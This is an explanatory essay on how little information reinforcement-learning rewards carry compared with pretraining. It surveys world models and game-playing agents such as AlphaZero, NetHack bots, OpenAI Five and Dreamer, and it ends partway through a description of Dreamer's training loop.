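An agent learns at most one bit from a success-or-failure reward, when it succeeds half the time. As its success rate rises above half, its successes become more predictable and it learns less again.

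The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel compares this with what a model learns from being given the right answer. Suppose an untrained language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (words or fragments of words) has to continue "The sky is". In pretraining, it receives the correct next token, "blue", which provides 16.6 bits of information. In RL, it samples a token and receives only whether that token was correct, which provides about 0.0002 bits. It would need about 300,000 samples for a 95% chance of producing "blue" at least once.

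A reward cannot teach more than the right answer does, because anyone who knows the right answer also knows whether the guess was right. Readers pointed this out in response to Patel, who had also argued that a reward teaches more once the model is right more than half the time. If a model gives three answers probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, the right answer gives 1.49 bits of information on average, and a reward for one sampled guess gives 0.91. The two amounts are equal only when there are two possible answers.

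The readers' other objection concerns how long a model trains at success rates where reward teaches little. Patel assumes each tenfold increase in the success rate takes about the same amount of compute, so a model spends nearly all its training in that range. Some readers replied that the known regularities concern error rates. If each tenfold reduction in errors takes the same amount of compute, raising the success rate from 90% to 99% takes as much as raising it from 0% to 90%, and a model spends far more of its training where reward is informative. Patel's argument is strongest for tasks on which a model's success rate starts near zero.

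Common training algorithms make rare successes even less useful. GRPO, a popular method for language models, has a model attempt the same task several times and compares each attempt with the group's average. If all attempts fail, every comparison is zero and the model learns nothing from that task. With a success rate of 1.2%, as in the third row of the table, a group of eight contains a success only 9% of the time. If it contains exactly one, *Explore More, Drift Less* (2026) calculates that the success gets a weight of $\sqrt{7} \approx 2.6$ and each failure about −0.4, so the one success dominates the update. The paper recommends running the untrained policy first, measuring its success rate on the hardest tasks, and choosing a group large enough to contain some successes. A group of 64 would contain at least one success 52% of the time, but at a success rate of 10⁻²⁰, no practical group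 would be large enough.

*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) shows the effect in practice. When trained with a sparse reward, a model that already produced the desired behaviour 26.6% of the time reached 85.9%. Another version went from 3.92% to 10.2%, and a third, which never produced the behaviour, stayed at zero. *The Coverage Principle* (2025) bases a theory of pretraining on this dependence on the starting model. A model has good coverage if good responses are rarely far less probable under the model than in the training data. The paper argues that next-token prediction helps later training mainly by providing this coverage.

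Two results show limits to how much coverage can help. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026) proves that, in the worst case, an algorithm that sees only final outcomes may need a number of rewards exponential in the output's length to improve much on the base model. Checking every token as the model writes it removes this exponential dependence, much as knowing how far it has got helps the agent on the lock. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) constructs a case in which the base model has good coverage but a basic RL algorithm still learns slowly. The policy loses its coverage during training, and its reward then stays flat for a long time. A penalty for straying from the base model does not guarantee that the policy recovers. A good prior is therefore close to necessary for learning from sparse reward by trial and error, but not sufficient.

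### From LeCun's cake to bits per token

Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook, made the general argument in 2016, before large language models existed, by comparing intelligence to a cake (recounted in Synced's *Yann LeCun Cake Analogy 2.0*, 2019). Most of the cake is unsupervised learning, in which a machine finds patterns in raw data. The icing is supervised learning from human labels, and the cherry is RL. In *A Path to AI*, LeCun (2017) roughly estimated that RL provides a few bits of information for some samples, human labels provide 10 to 10,000 bits per sample, and predicting future video frames provides millions of bits per sample. LeCun added that those millions of bits are unreliable and that the comparison was not meant as a criticism of RL.

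The same slides quote a calculation by Geoffrey Hinton. The brain has about 10¹⁴ synapses and a person lives for about 10⁹ seconds, so experience would have to constrain about 10⁵ synapses per second to set them all. Hinton argued that only perception supplies that many constraints, so most learning has to be unsupervised.

RL researchers answered with a joke picture of a cake covered in cherries. Pieter Abbeel, of the University of California, Berkeley, backed it up with hindsight experience replay, a method that gets a reward from a failed attempt by treating its outcome as the goal. An agent that tried to buy a ticket to York but bought one to Leeds has still learned how to buy a ticket to Leeds. With this method, the agent can learn something from every rollout whose outcome can be described as a goal, although an agent that never gets past the home page would learn only how to stay there.

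Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, applied the argument to language models in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025). Picking one token out of a vocabulary of up to 100,000 takes about 16 bits. Accounting for how common each token is leaves about 11 bits to learn, and late in pretraining the context makes the next token so predictable that only about 3 remain. As a check, Ord uses rough public figures to divide the storage in GPT-4's weights by the number of tokens in its training data, and also gets about 3 bits per token.

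In RL, a model may write 10,000 tokens of reasoning before its answer is marked right or wrong, which gives at most 0.0001 bits of information per token. For tasks that take a person an hour or more, Ord guesses that each attempt uses a million tokens, which lowers the maximum to 0.000001 bits per token. These rates are 30,000 to 3 million times lower than in late pretraining.

These figures are upper limits, and Ord warns against reading too much into them. A model may not learn all the information in a signal, partial scores can carry more than one bit, and much of the text on the internet has little value. Ord guesses that the shortage of information limits the breadth of what a model learns through RL more than its depth. DeepMind's Atari agents reached superhuman scores on individual games, but training on one game usually interfered with learning another.

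One defender of the claim about missing concepts has made similar but very rough estimates for people. Early vision delivers megabytes per second, and the most abstract summaries of what a person sees and hears perhaps carry kilobytes per second. Conscious decisions run at about 10 bits per second, according to published research. Dopamine, the brain's reward signal, might supply 3 bits per second, and success or failure at whole tasks might supply a few bits per minute or hour. If these guesses are anywhere near right, people get thousands of times more information from perception than from reward, even after the brain has discarded most of the raw detail. That fits the claim, though the estimates leave out the abilities people inherit from evolution.

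### Bits of selection

Byrnes offers another way to divide the credit between pretraining and RL, based on how much each raises the chance of completing a task. A stage of training that raises the chance from $p_0$ to $p_1$ supplies $\log_2(p_1/p_0)$ bits of selection. In Byrnes's made-up example, pretraining raises the chance from 10⁻¹⁰⁰ to 0.1%, which is about 322 bits, and RL then raises it to 90%, which is about 10 more. The 0.1% figure reflects experiments in which base models, given hundreds of attempts, solved most of the problems that their RL-trained versions could.

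On the combination lock, a prior that raises the chance of a good choice at each step from 10% to 90% supplies 63 bits of selection. If RL then raises the overall success rate from 12% to 90%, it adds only 3 bits, although it turns an agent that usually fails into one that usually succeeds.

The measure depends oddly on task length. Suppose a base model has a 10% chance of getting each of 20 steps right, and RL raises this to 95%. The overall success rate goes from 10⁻²⁰ to 36%, so the measure credits RL with 65 bits. The same improvement on a single step is worth about 3 bits. Byrnes considers a case like this and does not count it as RL finding a new path, because the model could already take every step. For long tasks, Byrnes would also lower the starting point, which leaves pretraining with most of the credit. A network that produces random tokens is even less likely to write a long correct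 answer than a short one.

But much of that credit is for producing words at all. Any stage of training that taught a random network to write grammatical English would be credited with hundreds of bits on any written task, even if it taught nothing about railways or tickets. Bits of selection therefore show that the starting point matters enormously, but they don't separate concepts from grammar or from habits of action, or measure how much compute each bit requires.

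Using estimates like Ord's, Byrnes suggests that RL might account for 0.01% of the information in a language model, and a similarly small share of the changes to its weights, even if it used half the training compute. A commenter disputed the claim about weights, arguing that when a rollout succeeds, the algorithm makes every token in it more likely, so the weights can move about as much as if the model had trained on that text directly.

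### Few bits, aimed at the task

Millidge points out that RL can take a language model from hardly managing a task to near-perfect performance in a few hundred to a few thousand training steps. Sometimes ten steps bring a clear gain, while pretraining achieves almost nothing in that many. We would not expect RL to have such a large effect if reward carries so little information.

Millidge attributes this to how relevant the bits are to the task. Most of what a model learns by predicting text, such as which synonym an author will choose, has no bearing on whether it can fix a bug. A reward carries at most one bit, but all of it concerns success at the task. In Millidge's terms, pretraining provides more total signal, while RL has a better signal-to-noise ratio.

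Whether pretraining or RL provides more information about a task depends on the fraction of pretraining bits that are relevant to it. At 3 bits per token, 10,000 tokens of pretraining provide 30,000 bits, while a rollout of the same length provides one. If one pretraining bit in 1,000 is relevant to the task, pretraining is still 30 times as informative about it. If only one in 100,000 is, RL is about three times as informative. Nobody has measured this fraction. It presumably differs between tasks, and it should fall during pretraining as the model finishes learning what is easy to learn.

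Millidge supports the claim that the objective makes the difference by comparing RL with training a model to predict its own successful rollouts token by token. According to Millidge, the prediction method works worse than RL, even though both use the same text. Counting bits would suggest that prediction should work far better, because it gives feedback on every token.

Experiments with adapters offer a more direct test. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that developers train while the rest of the network stays fixed. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* estimates that if each attempt at a problem gives at most one bit, a run with 10,000 maths problems and 32 attempts at each gives at most 320,000 bits to store. The smallest standard adapter for an 8-billion-parameter model has 3 million parameters, which should be more than enough. As predicted, RL with this adapter worked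 as well as RL on the whole network. But in supervised training on large datasets, small adapters ran out of capacity.

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, went much further. They used RL to train 13 numbers, or 26 bytes, in a 7-billion-parameter model. Its score on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, rose from 76% to 91%. Training the same 13 numbers on worked solutions raised it to 83%. With 120 numbers, RL reached 95% and supervised training 84%. Morris and colleagues explain the gap much as Millidge does. They argue that a worked solution doesn't show which of its features matter, so a model trained on it uses capacity on all of them. In RL, the features that matter for reward recur across many attempts and the rest cancel out.

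School mathematics can't fit into 26 bytes, so the ability must already have been in the model. This is some of the clearest evidence that a small change can bring out a large ability. However, the headline gain exaggerates the effect. Morris and colleagues also list a score of 88% for the same untrained model on the same problems under a different test procedure, so part of the improvement may be in how the model presents its answers. Across six maths tests, most of them harder, the 13 numbers raised the average score from 40% to 50%, while training all 7.6 billion parameters raised it to 55%. The supervised comparison is also an imperfect test of Millidge's idea, because the worked solutions came from outside the model.

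Training with rewards can fail to teach a model information that it rarely or never guesses correctly. In *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, Tan, Du and Feng (2026) hid random codes among the training questions for a small language model, which could answer those questions only by memorising the codes. Supervised training stored 92% of the information in two-digit codes and 60% of that in eight-digit ones. GRPO, which learns from rewards, stored none of either. Under GRPO, the model made 1,536 guesses for each two-digit code that appeared 64 times in the training set, and at most 10 of them were right. It never guessed an eight-digit code correctly.

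But the one-bit limit is less strict than it looks. On three-digit addition, where the model already got most answers right, Tan and colleagues found that a model trained with GRPO stored about 57 bits specific to its training examples, compared with 193 for one trained with supervision to the same accuracy. Rewarding a right answer reinforces the whole answer, so reward can strengthen detailed content as long as the model already produces that content often enough by itself. Reward alone could therefore make an agent on the railway's website use a search box more reliably, but would hardly ever teach it a station code that it never guesses.

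### Training from scratch, mid-training and what remains conjecture

Millidge uses the same reasoning to explain why RL from scratch was so different. An Atari agent had to learn everything from reward, including how to see, so it needed vast amounts of play to learn games that people pick up in minutes. People already know how to see and act, so they need only a small adjustment. Making the agents' networks bigger did not help much, since reward supplied too little information to make use of the extra capacity. Exploration made this worse, because an agent with a bad policy collects bad data and learns another bad policy from it. Pretraining avoids this problem because the text a model learns from does not depend on what the model does.

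RL on a pretrained model still supplies few bits, so Millidge expects it to fail when the model needs to change a lot. Developers deal with this through mid-training, which is further predictive training on data that resembles the tasks. Ordinary web text contains few examples of someone operating a computer step by step, so a model fresh from pretraining might almost never complete a booking. Mid-training on such examples raises its success rate until some attempts in each group succeed, and leaves RL with less to change. In the table for the lock, raising the success rate at each step from 50% to 80% would cut the average number of attempts per success from a million to 87. But that gain comes from demonstrations of competent behaviour, so it is better evidence for the value of a good starting policy than for the claim that concepts were missing.

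Millidge calls the whole account speculative. Theory and experiments both give good support to the claim that successful rollouts need to be reasonably common. The claim that RL's advantage comes from its signal-to-noise ratio has much less support, because Millidge cites no measurements of that ratio. Millidge also suggests that pretraining leaves a network moving around above narrow valleys in the loss landscape, and that RL's cleaner signal lets it drop into one. This would explain the sudden gains, but so would the simpler idea that the model already had the ability and rarely used it. Atari agents learned well from old data, while RL on language models can collapse because of tiny numerical differences between the software that generates rollouts and the software that trains on them. Millidge conjectures that this happens because a pretrained network is so finely tuned that almost any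 careless change harms it.

### Bits are not capabilities, and search adds more of them

Several readers of Ord, Patel and Byrnes objected that the number of bits a model receives is a poor guide to what it can do. One noted that OpenAI's o3 might have gotten only a millionth of its information from RL, yet it improved on its predecessor GPT-4o by far more than a millionth. Another pointed out that a complete RL algorithm fits into about 500 lines of code, so general methods of learning and reasoning may take little information to specify but matter far more than millions of facts. The key world is a small example, since one yes-or-no variable there is the difference between an agent that never reaches the goal and one that always does.

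This objection makes compute and bit counts weaker evidence of importance, but it does not solve the practical problem that a short program can be very hard to find by trial and error. The 20 choices that open the combination lock amount to only 66 bits, but a random agent would need 10²⁰ attempts to find them.

The strongest counterexample to the information argument is AlphaZero. Patel notes that playing against itself kept its chance of winning near 50%, where a result carries the most information, though that is still at most one bit per game. But as a reader replied, such systems learn from much more than the result. Before each move, AlphaZero searches through possible continuations, which gives it a better estimate of which moves are good than its network gives alone. It then trains the network to predict which moves the search favored. A Go board has 361 points, and a player can also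 pass, so the choice of a move can carry up to 8.5 bits. If the network learns one bit from each search, a game of 200 moves provides 200 bits, compared with at most one from its result.

These extra bits come from computation. The rules of Go already determine which moves are good, so strictly speaking the search adds no information about the game, but it makes the information in the rules usable. Arguments based only on what the environment reveals don't account for this. They apply best to agents that have no reliable model to search, such as the early web agents.

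Learned world models are another problem for the information argument. In his slides, LeCun recommends Dyna because an agent that predicts what it will see next learns from every observation, rewarded or not. The world-model agents of the 2010s predicted frame after frame, so they had far more than a few bits per rollout to learn from. A shortage of reward can help explain why model-free agents remained narrow, but if the world models also fell short, the more likely reason is that nearly all of each agent's frames came from a single game or simulated robot.

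## The historical record of models written by hand

A hand-written model needs no training data, so it avoids the problem of being trained on only one game. But if its success depends on how completely it describes a domain, results should get worse as domains become harder to describe. Programmers could write down all the rules of chess and most of what matters about how a car moves, but in an Atari game they had to choose which objects to describe.

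### Games with complete rules

AlphaZero had complete models of the three games it played, chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess). Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) report in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* that the program used the exact rules to plan its moves and score finished games. The rules also determined the format of its inputs and outputs. In chess, the network received 119 grids of 64 numbers and chose among 4,672 encoded moves. Most of the grids showed where each kind of piece stood in the last eight positions. Beyond the rules, the designers supplied only the typical number of legal moves, which set how much the program experimented, and a limit on game length.

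A few of the grids held facts that the positions of the pieces don't show. For example, a player whose king has moved and come back can no longer castle, even though the pieces are where they were before. Without that fact, AlphaZero would have had the same problem as the agent that could not tell whether it was carrying the key. But every such variable appears in the rules of chess, so the designers had a complete list to work from.

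AlphaZero learned everything else by playing against itself, starting from random moves and running 800 simulations before each one. Silver and colleagues trained a separate network for each game and then had it play 100 games against a leading program:

| Game | Training games | Training time | Opponent | Won | Drawn | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 44 million | 9 hours | Stockfish | 28 | 72 | 0 |
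| Shogi | 24 million | 12 hours | Elmo | 90 | 2 | 8 |
| Go | 21 million | 34 hours | AlphaGo Zero (after 3 days' training) | 60 | – | 40 |

The short training times depended on 5,000 specialised chips that generated games in parallel. Chess programmers complained that Stockfish had too little memory and an unnatural time limit of one minute per move. DeepMind later held a 1,000-game match under fairer conditions, and AlphaZero won 155 games and lost 6.

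Stockfish at the time evaluated positions using hand-written features, such as pawn structure and king safety, and used a book of openings. AlphaZero, which had neither, rediscovered all twelve of the most popular human openings and beat Stockfish while examining 80,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million. Earlier programs had combined RL with hand-written chess concepts. NeuroChess used 175 such features and won 13% of its games against the program GnuChess. Giraffe was given maps of which pieces attacked and defended each square, and played at about the level of an international master. AlphaZero's results prove that an agent with exact rules can manage without hand-written features, but they don't prove that the features held the earlier programs back, because AlphaZero had far more computing power than either.

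What AlphaZero learned was narrow, however. As the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) notes, a network trained on shogi cannot play Go well. (DeepMind's later MuZero did without the rules, but it too trained separately on each game.)

This approach can also work when the rules are too long to fit on a page. In Slay the Spire, the player fights through a tower while assembling a deck from hundreds of cards, and the cards that turn up are random. *Amber Eye*, by a programmer who goes by 8e9f, describes an AlphaZero-style engine for the game. The engine started with almost no knowledge of the game and played 13.8 million games on a desktop computer in about a month. It then won 90 of 100 runs with one of the game's characters at the highest difficulty, without knowing the random draws in advance.

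Planning isn't always necessary either. Craftax is a survival game written for RL research, in which players craft tools, learn spells and explore a dungeon. In *Lessons from reaching level 6 in Craftax*, Cornelisse (2026) trained a model-free agent with a memory and no pretraining. It reached 71% of the maximum possible reward, and learned to make armour, cast fireballs and fight its way down to the sixth dungeon level. Training took 20 billion steps, which would last 63 years at ten steps a second. The agent used the hand-written game only for inexpensive, unlimited practice, which is also what simulators mostly provide for robots.

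### Physics written by hand

Programmers know the equations for rigid bodies, but friction, airflow and electric motors are harder to model. To compensate, programmers either vary the simulator's settings at random, so that the policy has to work under many versions of the physics, or measure the simulator's errors against a real machine and train a network to correct them.

In 2019 Jemin Hwangbo and colleagues at ETH Zurich used the second approach to train ANYmal, a four-legged robot. They wrote the physics of its body by hand but trained a small network on real data to predict how its motors respond. The resulting policies worked on the real robot, which ran faster than it had before and could get back up after a fall. Swift, a racing drone from the University of Zurich, also trained in a simulator corrected with data from real flights. In 2023 it won 15 of its 25 races against three human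 champions. Its developers had chosen the course in advance and had not trained it to recover from a crash.

Gigaflow, a driving simulator and training method that Apple's researchers published in 2025, worked at a much larger scale. The researchers supplied the maps, the reward, a way to assign destinations, and what *SHRED* (2026) describes as a "jerk-actuated bicycle" model. This model treats a vehicle as if it had one front and one rear wheel, and the agent controls how quickly its acceleration changes. The policy learned how to drive entirely through self-play, in which every road user follows a copy of the same policy. *TerraZero* (2026) points out that the traffic therefore becomes more competent as the policy does, so nobody has to design a series of increasingly difficult training tasks.

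A single policy learned to act as a car, a cyclist or a pedestrian over 1.6 billion simulated kilometres, without any examples of human driving. In a long test, it drove more than 3 million simulated kilometres between incidents (collisions or leaving the road). The other road users in that test were copies of the same policy, so the result does not show how safely it would drive among people. *SPACeR* (2025) names the difference between self-play and human driving as one of the main obstacles to using such policies on real roads. For example, a policy could learn to merge by relying on other drivers to brake in a way that no person would.

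*What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) describes an attempt to reproduce Gigaflow's results with other software, as a step towards driving in the Estonian city of Tartu. Its models did not reach Gigaflow's performance. The researchers also made major changes to the training process, so the shortfall may be due more to those changes than to any problem with Gigaflow.

The larger difficulty is that Gigaflow's agents never had to interpret sensor data. The simulator gave them the exact state of the traffic around them, which hardly any sensor on a real car can supply, according to *Pictura* (2026). Such a simulator represents a driving scene as boxes, lanes and lines. A pedestrian is already marked as a kind of box, so the agent only has to learn how to respond, whereas a real car must first find the pedestrian in a camera image. *SHRED* mentions TerraTransfer, which connects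 a self-play policy to a vision network pretrained on images. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) instead trains agents on simulated camera views.

This division of labour fits half of the claim about missing concepts. People wrote the concepts into the simulator, RL learned to act on them, and problems arose where the concepts had to come from raw images. But learning to act on those concepts still took a lot of experience. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* reports that self-play requires billions of steps, even though an agent that reads the simulator's state starts with every box correctly labelled.

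### A vocabulary of objects

Other researchers wrote down only the kinds of things a game contains and had the agent learn the rules. *An Object-Oriented Representation for Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Diuk, Cohen and Littman, 2008) gives a complete example. It adapts the Markov decision process, the standard description of an environment as states, actions, rewards and the probabilities of moving between states. In the object-oriented version, a state is a collection of objects, each belonging to a class.

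The test environment is a grid on which a taxi has to collect a passenger and drive to a destination. It has four classes of object: taxi, passenger, destination and wall. Before each action, the agent answers seven yes-or-no questions: whether there is a wall immediately north, south, east or west of the taxi (four questions), whether the taxi is on the passenger's square, whether it is on the destination, and whether the passenger is in the taxi.

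Suppose the taxi has a wall to the north and another to the west, and the passenger is aboard. Writing 1 for yes and 0 for no, the answers are 1001001. The taxi drives east and its horizontal position goes up by one. Now there is no wall to the west, so the answers are 1000001. It drives east again, with the same effect. The agent compares the two strings and replaces the answer that differed with an asterisk:

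$$1001001 \;\oplus\; 1000001 \;=\; 100{*}001$$

The asterisk means that a wall to the west makes no difference to driving east. The agent can't yet rule out the wall to the north or the passenger as requirements, because both were present each time. After trips without them, those answers turn into asterisks too, leaving \*\*0\*\*\*\*, which means that driving east works if there is no wall to the east. The agent also has to identify the type of effect. The first move could have meant "add one to the position" or "set the position to 3". The second move took the taxi to 4, so only "add one" fits both moves.

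The rule applies to every square, including those the taxi has never visited, so the learner needed less experience than Factored R-max did. Factored R-max also learned a model and explored optimistically, and Diuk and colleagues gave it some useful features of its own. But it described the taxi by its coordinates, so it had to discover each wall as a separate exception.

| | Small grid (500 states) | Large grid (7,200 states) |
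|---|---|---|
| Steps with coordinates | 1,676 | 19,866 |
| Steps with objects | 529 | 821 |

When the agent represented the world as objects, it learned the small grid with less than a third of the experience it needed without them. On the large grid it needed only about one twenty-fourth as much, because once it had learned how one kind of wall worked, more walls of that kind required little extra experience.

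Diuk and colleagues then tried the first screen of Pitfall, an Atari game in which a man runs through a jungle. Their agent learned how the screen worked in 494 actions (4,810 frames, or about 80 seconds of play). On its next attempt it crossed the screen by the best route, jumping over a hole and a log.

Those 80 seconds depended on a good deal of human work. The designers listed six classes of object, including "ladder" and "log", and wrote a program that recognised them by clusters of colour. They added diagonal versions of the "next to" relation because getting on and off ladders required them. They bundled joystick signals into seven actions such as "jump right", and decided which kinds of effect the agent would consider. The algorithm also assumed that nothing in the game happens at random.

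A class of object missing from the designers' list can spoil a rule across the whole grid. If the designers left out a locked gate, for example, the taxi could drive east into it and not move. The algorithm would store the seven answers at that moment as a case in which driving east fails, and from then on it would predict failure on every square with the same seven answers. The same generalisation that made learning fast would spread the error, and nothing in the algorithm removes a wrong entry. Diuk and colleagues hoped that later algorithms would learn the classes themselves.

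*Schema Networks* (Kansky, Silver and colleagues, 2017) applied a similar idea to Breakout, where a paddle bounces a ball at a wall of bricks. Its agent learned from data which events cause which, and could reason backwards from a goal to the actions needed to achieve it. It learned faster than two neural agents and coped better with changes to the game, such as a paddle in a different place. But it worked from a list of the objects on the screen, so another program had to find them first.

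EMPA, which Pedro Tsividis and colleagues describe in *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning* (2021), has a more general vocabulary. It starts with the ideas of objects, physics, agents and goals, which psychologists think infants already have, and uses them to guess the rules of a new game. It then tests its guesses, for example by touching an unfamiliar object to find out what it does. On 90 simple video games, EMPA learned about as quickly as people did, in minutes of play.

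EMPA is probably the best evidence from before large language models that the right concepts let an agent learn from little experience. Its handful of starting concepts worked across dozens of games, without a new list of objects for each. But the games came from a family that programmers can describe in exactly those concepts, and EMPA was given the objects instead of having to identify them. A web page has objects too, but an agent must understand the word "Non-refundable" to know what matters about a button with that label.

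### NetHack, where hand-coded bots beat neural networks

NetHack is a text-based dungeon game from 1987. Its source code is public, so in principle anyone can have a complete model of it. A player has to go down about 50 levels, find an amulet and bring it back up. The dungeon is different each time, there are hundreds of types of monsters and objects, and a player whose character dies has to start over.

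In the 2021 NetHack Challenge, entrants could either train an agent or program one by hand. *Insights from the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge* (Hambro, Mohanty and colleagues, 2022) reports that hand-coded bots took the first three places. The winner, AutoAscend, had a median score of 5,300, nearly three times that of the best entry in the neural track. Even that entry was a hybrid that used a trained network for fighting and fixed rules for exploring, eating and deciding when to fight.

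AutoAscend switches between strategies that its programmers wrote, and it uses no reinforcement learning. It records things that are no longer on the screen, such as the layout of levels it has left. If a monster appears, fighting interrupts exploration, and if the fight goes badly, emergency healing interrupts the fight. It eats safe, fresh corpses until it is full, eats its stored rations if it gets hungry, and prays if it is about to faint from hunger, though never twice within 500 turns.

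A network trained from scratch has to discover such rules from their effect on the score, which may not appear for thousands of moves. The team from Kakao Brain trained each of its networks for 10 billion steps. Another team found that its agent often got stuck exploring the menus. Hambro and colleagues also observe that there was no obvious way to give an RL agent what players had written on the NetHack wiki, which a programmer could read.

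The bots still came nowhere near winning. A score of 5,300 is only a little better than a beginner's, and human players who win average 6.98 million points. The contest's scoring also rewarded caution, so some entries stayed on the first level or ended their games early to protect their median score. AutoAscend's own characters often fainted from hunger and died, despite the three rules.

Networks still fell short when rare reward was no longer an obstacle. In *NetHack is Hard to Hack*, Piterbarg, Pinto and Fergus (2023) trained networks to imitate the AutoAscend bot, using more than 3 billion of its moves from over 100,000 games. The networks scored well below the bot. Labeling the training data with the strategy the bot was following raised the median score by about 50%. Larger networks and additional RL also helped but did not close the gap, and the gains from more data were too small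 to suggest that more data would close it.

So exploration alone doesn't explain the NetHack results. The benefit from the strategy labels suggests that the networks had trouble forming variables like "currently looking for food", which the bot's programmers had written in. That favours the claim about missing concepts, but Piterbarg and colleagues trained each network for only 48 hours on a single graphics processor. With much more compute, the networks might have formed the same variables without labels.

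Pretrained models did poorly at first too. The *NetHack Learning Environment* page of BALROG, a benchmark that tests language models on games, measures progress by how often human players who got equally far went on to win. OpenAI's o1-preview, from 2024, averaged 1.57%. By 2026 the best published episode, by GPT-6 Astra, scored 20.6%. In *PRO-LONG*, Fox, Wang and colleagues (2026) got 25.7% in a single game from an agent that could search a full log of its moves. When the agent kept its log across five attempts at the same dungeon, its best result was 40.8%. Being able to explain NetHack's rules was not enough, because models also had to keep track of thousands of moves.

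GPT-6 Astra won NetHack on September 21, 2026. Kenny, who describes the win in *An LLM Beat NetHack* (2026), had spent months building software to help language models play and had assumed that a win would depend on getting that software exactly right. Astra instead wrote its own, with access to NetHack's source code, and won on its third attempt after 37,140 turns. It played a dwarven Valkyrie, one of the easiest characters.

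Two months later, the software-testing company Antithesis published a very different kind of success. In *Beating the frontier on NetHack*, Ryan, Khan and Wilson (2026) report that their product finds a winning sequence of moves within five minutes in nearly 80% of dungeons. They dismiss earlier wins by bots and by Astra as narrow escapes with lucky dungeons and easy characters. But their system runs the real game under full control and searches through its possible futures, so a fatal move wastes only some computation, whereas an ordinary player can't take a move back. Programs that capable AI agents helped write also set the search's goals. The result shows how valuable an exact model is in a rich domain, but not what an agent could learn there from nothing.

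### OpenAI Five

In Dota 2, two teams of five heroes fight in real time on a map that each team can only partly see. OpenAI Five learned the game through ten months of self-play. Unlike AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for StarCraft II, it did not begin by imitating human games. In April 2019 it beat OG, the reigning world champions, 2–0, and then won 99.4% of 7,257 games against the public.

*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes a model-free agent that used a hand-designed description of the game's current state. At each step, the network received about 16,000 values, such as the position and health of every visible unit, instead of the picture that human players see. OpenAI's researchers also designed a reward that gave credit for both intermediate achievements and winning. Fixed scripts decided which items to buy and controlled the courier that delivers them.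 The agent played only 17 of the game's more than 100 heroes.

OpenAI estimated that the agent had practised for the equivalent of 45,000 years. As with driving, an agent that was given its basic concepts still needed an enormous amount of RL. Defenders of the claim about missing concepts can reply that "health" and "position" are only raw material, and that the network had to form the concepts it needed to win, such as a lane that is about to fall or an enemy who is probably waiting in the trees. They may well be right. But if any concept an agent turns out to need can count as one it lacked, no amount of training could contradict the claim. To make it testable, its defenders have to name the concepts in advance, as Diuk and colleagues did with the taxi.

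### How far a case history can settle the question

AlphaZero, Swift and EMPA are quite different kinds of success, and any one of them is enough to refute the claim that hand-built models did not work. They are much weaker evidence about why other agents failed. Researchers picked board games and races partly because a program could simulate them quickly and determine who had won, so complete rules, fast simulated practice and clear rewards tend to occur together. Because the web in the 2010s had none of the three, comparing it with Go cannot show which one made the difference.

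NetHack has exact rules, a fast simulator and a running score, but agents trained from scratch still did badly at it in 2021. This is evidence against the idea that complete rules are sufficient, though those agents did not use the rules to plan. The successes with Slay the Spire and Craftax in 2026 leave open the possibility that planning, or just more training, would have been enough to do well at NetHack.

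Failures are also missing from the record. A team whose agent never learns to book a flight usually doesn't publish a paper, so nobody knows how many such attempts there were or how large their budgets were. The NetHack Challenge is a rare exception, because its organisers counted every entrant. Of 483 entrants, 28 beat the organisers' baseline agent, and 8 beat it by at least a third. If only those eight had published, hand-coding and RL would both look like reliable ways to make progress on NetHack.

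## Benchmark results of world models learned from scratch

Benchmarks are the best evidence about learned world models because researchers report scores on a fixed list of tasks, including those where their agent makes no progress. The scores show that networks can form useful concepts from interaction alone, though they usually need a lot of experience and learn one game at a time.

### From joint angles to pictures

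An agent that plans with a learned model is most likely to go wrong where the model has little data. PILCO, which Marc Deisenroth and Carl Rasmussen published in 2011, reduced this risk by estimating the uncertainty of every prediction and taking it into account when evaluating policies. Its model was a Gaussian process, a statistical method whose uncertainty grows with distance from the data. PILCO learned to swing up and balance a pole on a real cart after less than 20 seconds of practice. But Gaussian processes become very slow as data accumulate, so PILCO suited only small problems.

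In 2018 Kurtland Chua and colleagues introduced PETS, a method that replaced the Gaussian process with a group of neural networks. Each network predicts a range of outcomes to account for randomness in the world, and disagreement between the networks shows where they have too little data. On a simulated running robot, PETS did as well as a leading model-free method with an eighth of the experience.

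Both methods usually received positions, angles and speeds as input, so people had already chosen the variables. In 2018, David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber used images as input instead. The survey *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) credits them with reviving the idea of a world model for deep learning. In Ha and Schmidhuber's system, one network compressed each frame of a game into a few dozen numbers. A second learned to predict the next set of numbers from the current set and the agent's action. A third, very small network chose the actions.

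In a level of the game Doom where the player has to dodge fireballs, the third network trained entirely on the second network's predictions. When those predictions contained little randomness, the agent exploited the model's errors by learning to rely on imagined monsters that hardly ever fired. It survived for 2,086 steps on average inside the model but only 193 in the real game, which was worse than moving at random. Adding randomness made the model harder to exploit, and the agent then survived for 1,092 steps in the real game.

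Ha and Schmidhuber trained this model on random play, so it never saw anyone act competently. This makes the experiment a rare clean test of the claim about missing concepts, and the result fits the claim. Once the model was trained, a policy with only about a thousand parameters was enough. But random play in this level reveals most of what can happen there. In a game with a locked door, random play might never reveal what is behind it.

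Danijar Hafner and colleagues kept the compressed state but had the agent collect new data as it improved. Their PlaNet agent planned at every step by trying out many sequences of actions in its model. It controlled simulated robots using only camera images, and performed nearly as well as a strong model-free agent that had practiced roughly a hundred times as much. Planning at every step is slow, so their next agent, Dreamer, used the model to train a policy that could act without planning.

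### Dreamer's training loop

Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2025), in *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, describe the third version of Dreamer. DreamerV3 repeats five steps:

1. The agent acts in the environment and stores what it observed, what it did and what reward it received.
2. The world model trains on stretches of this stored experience.
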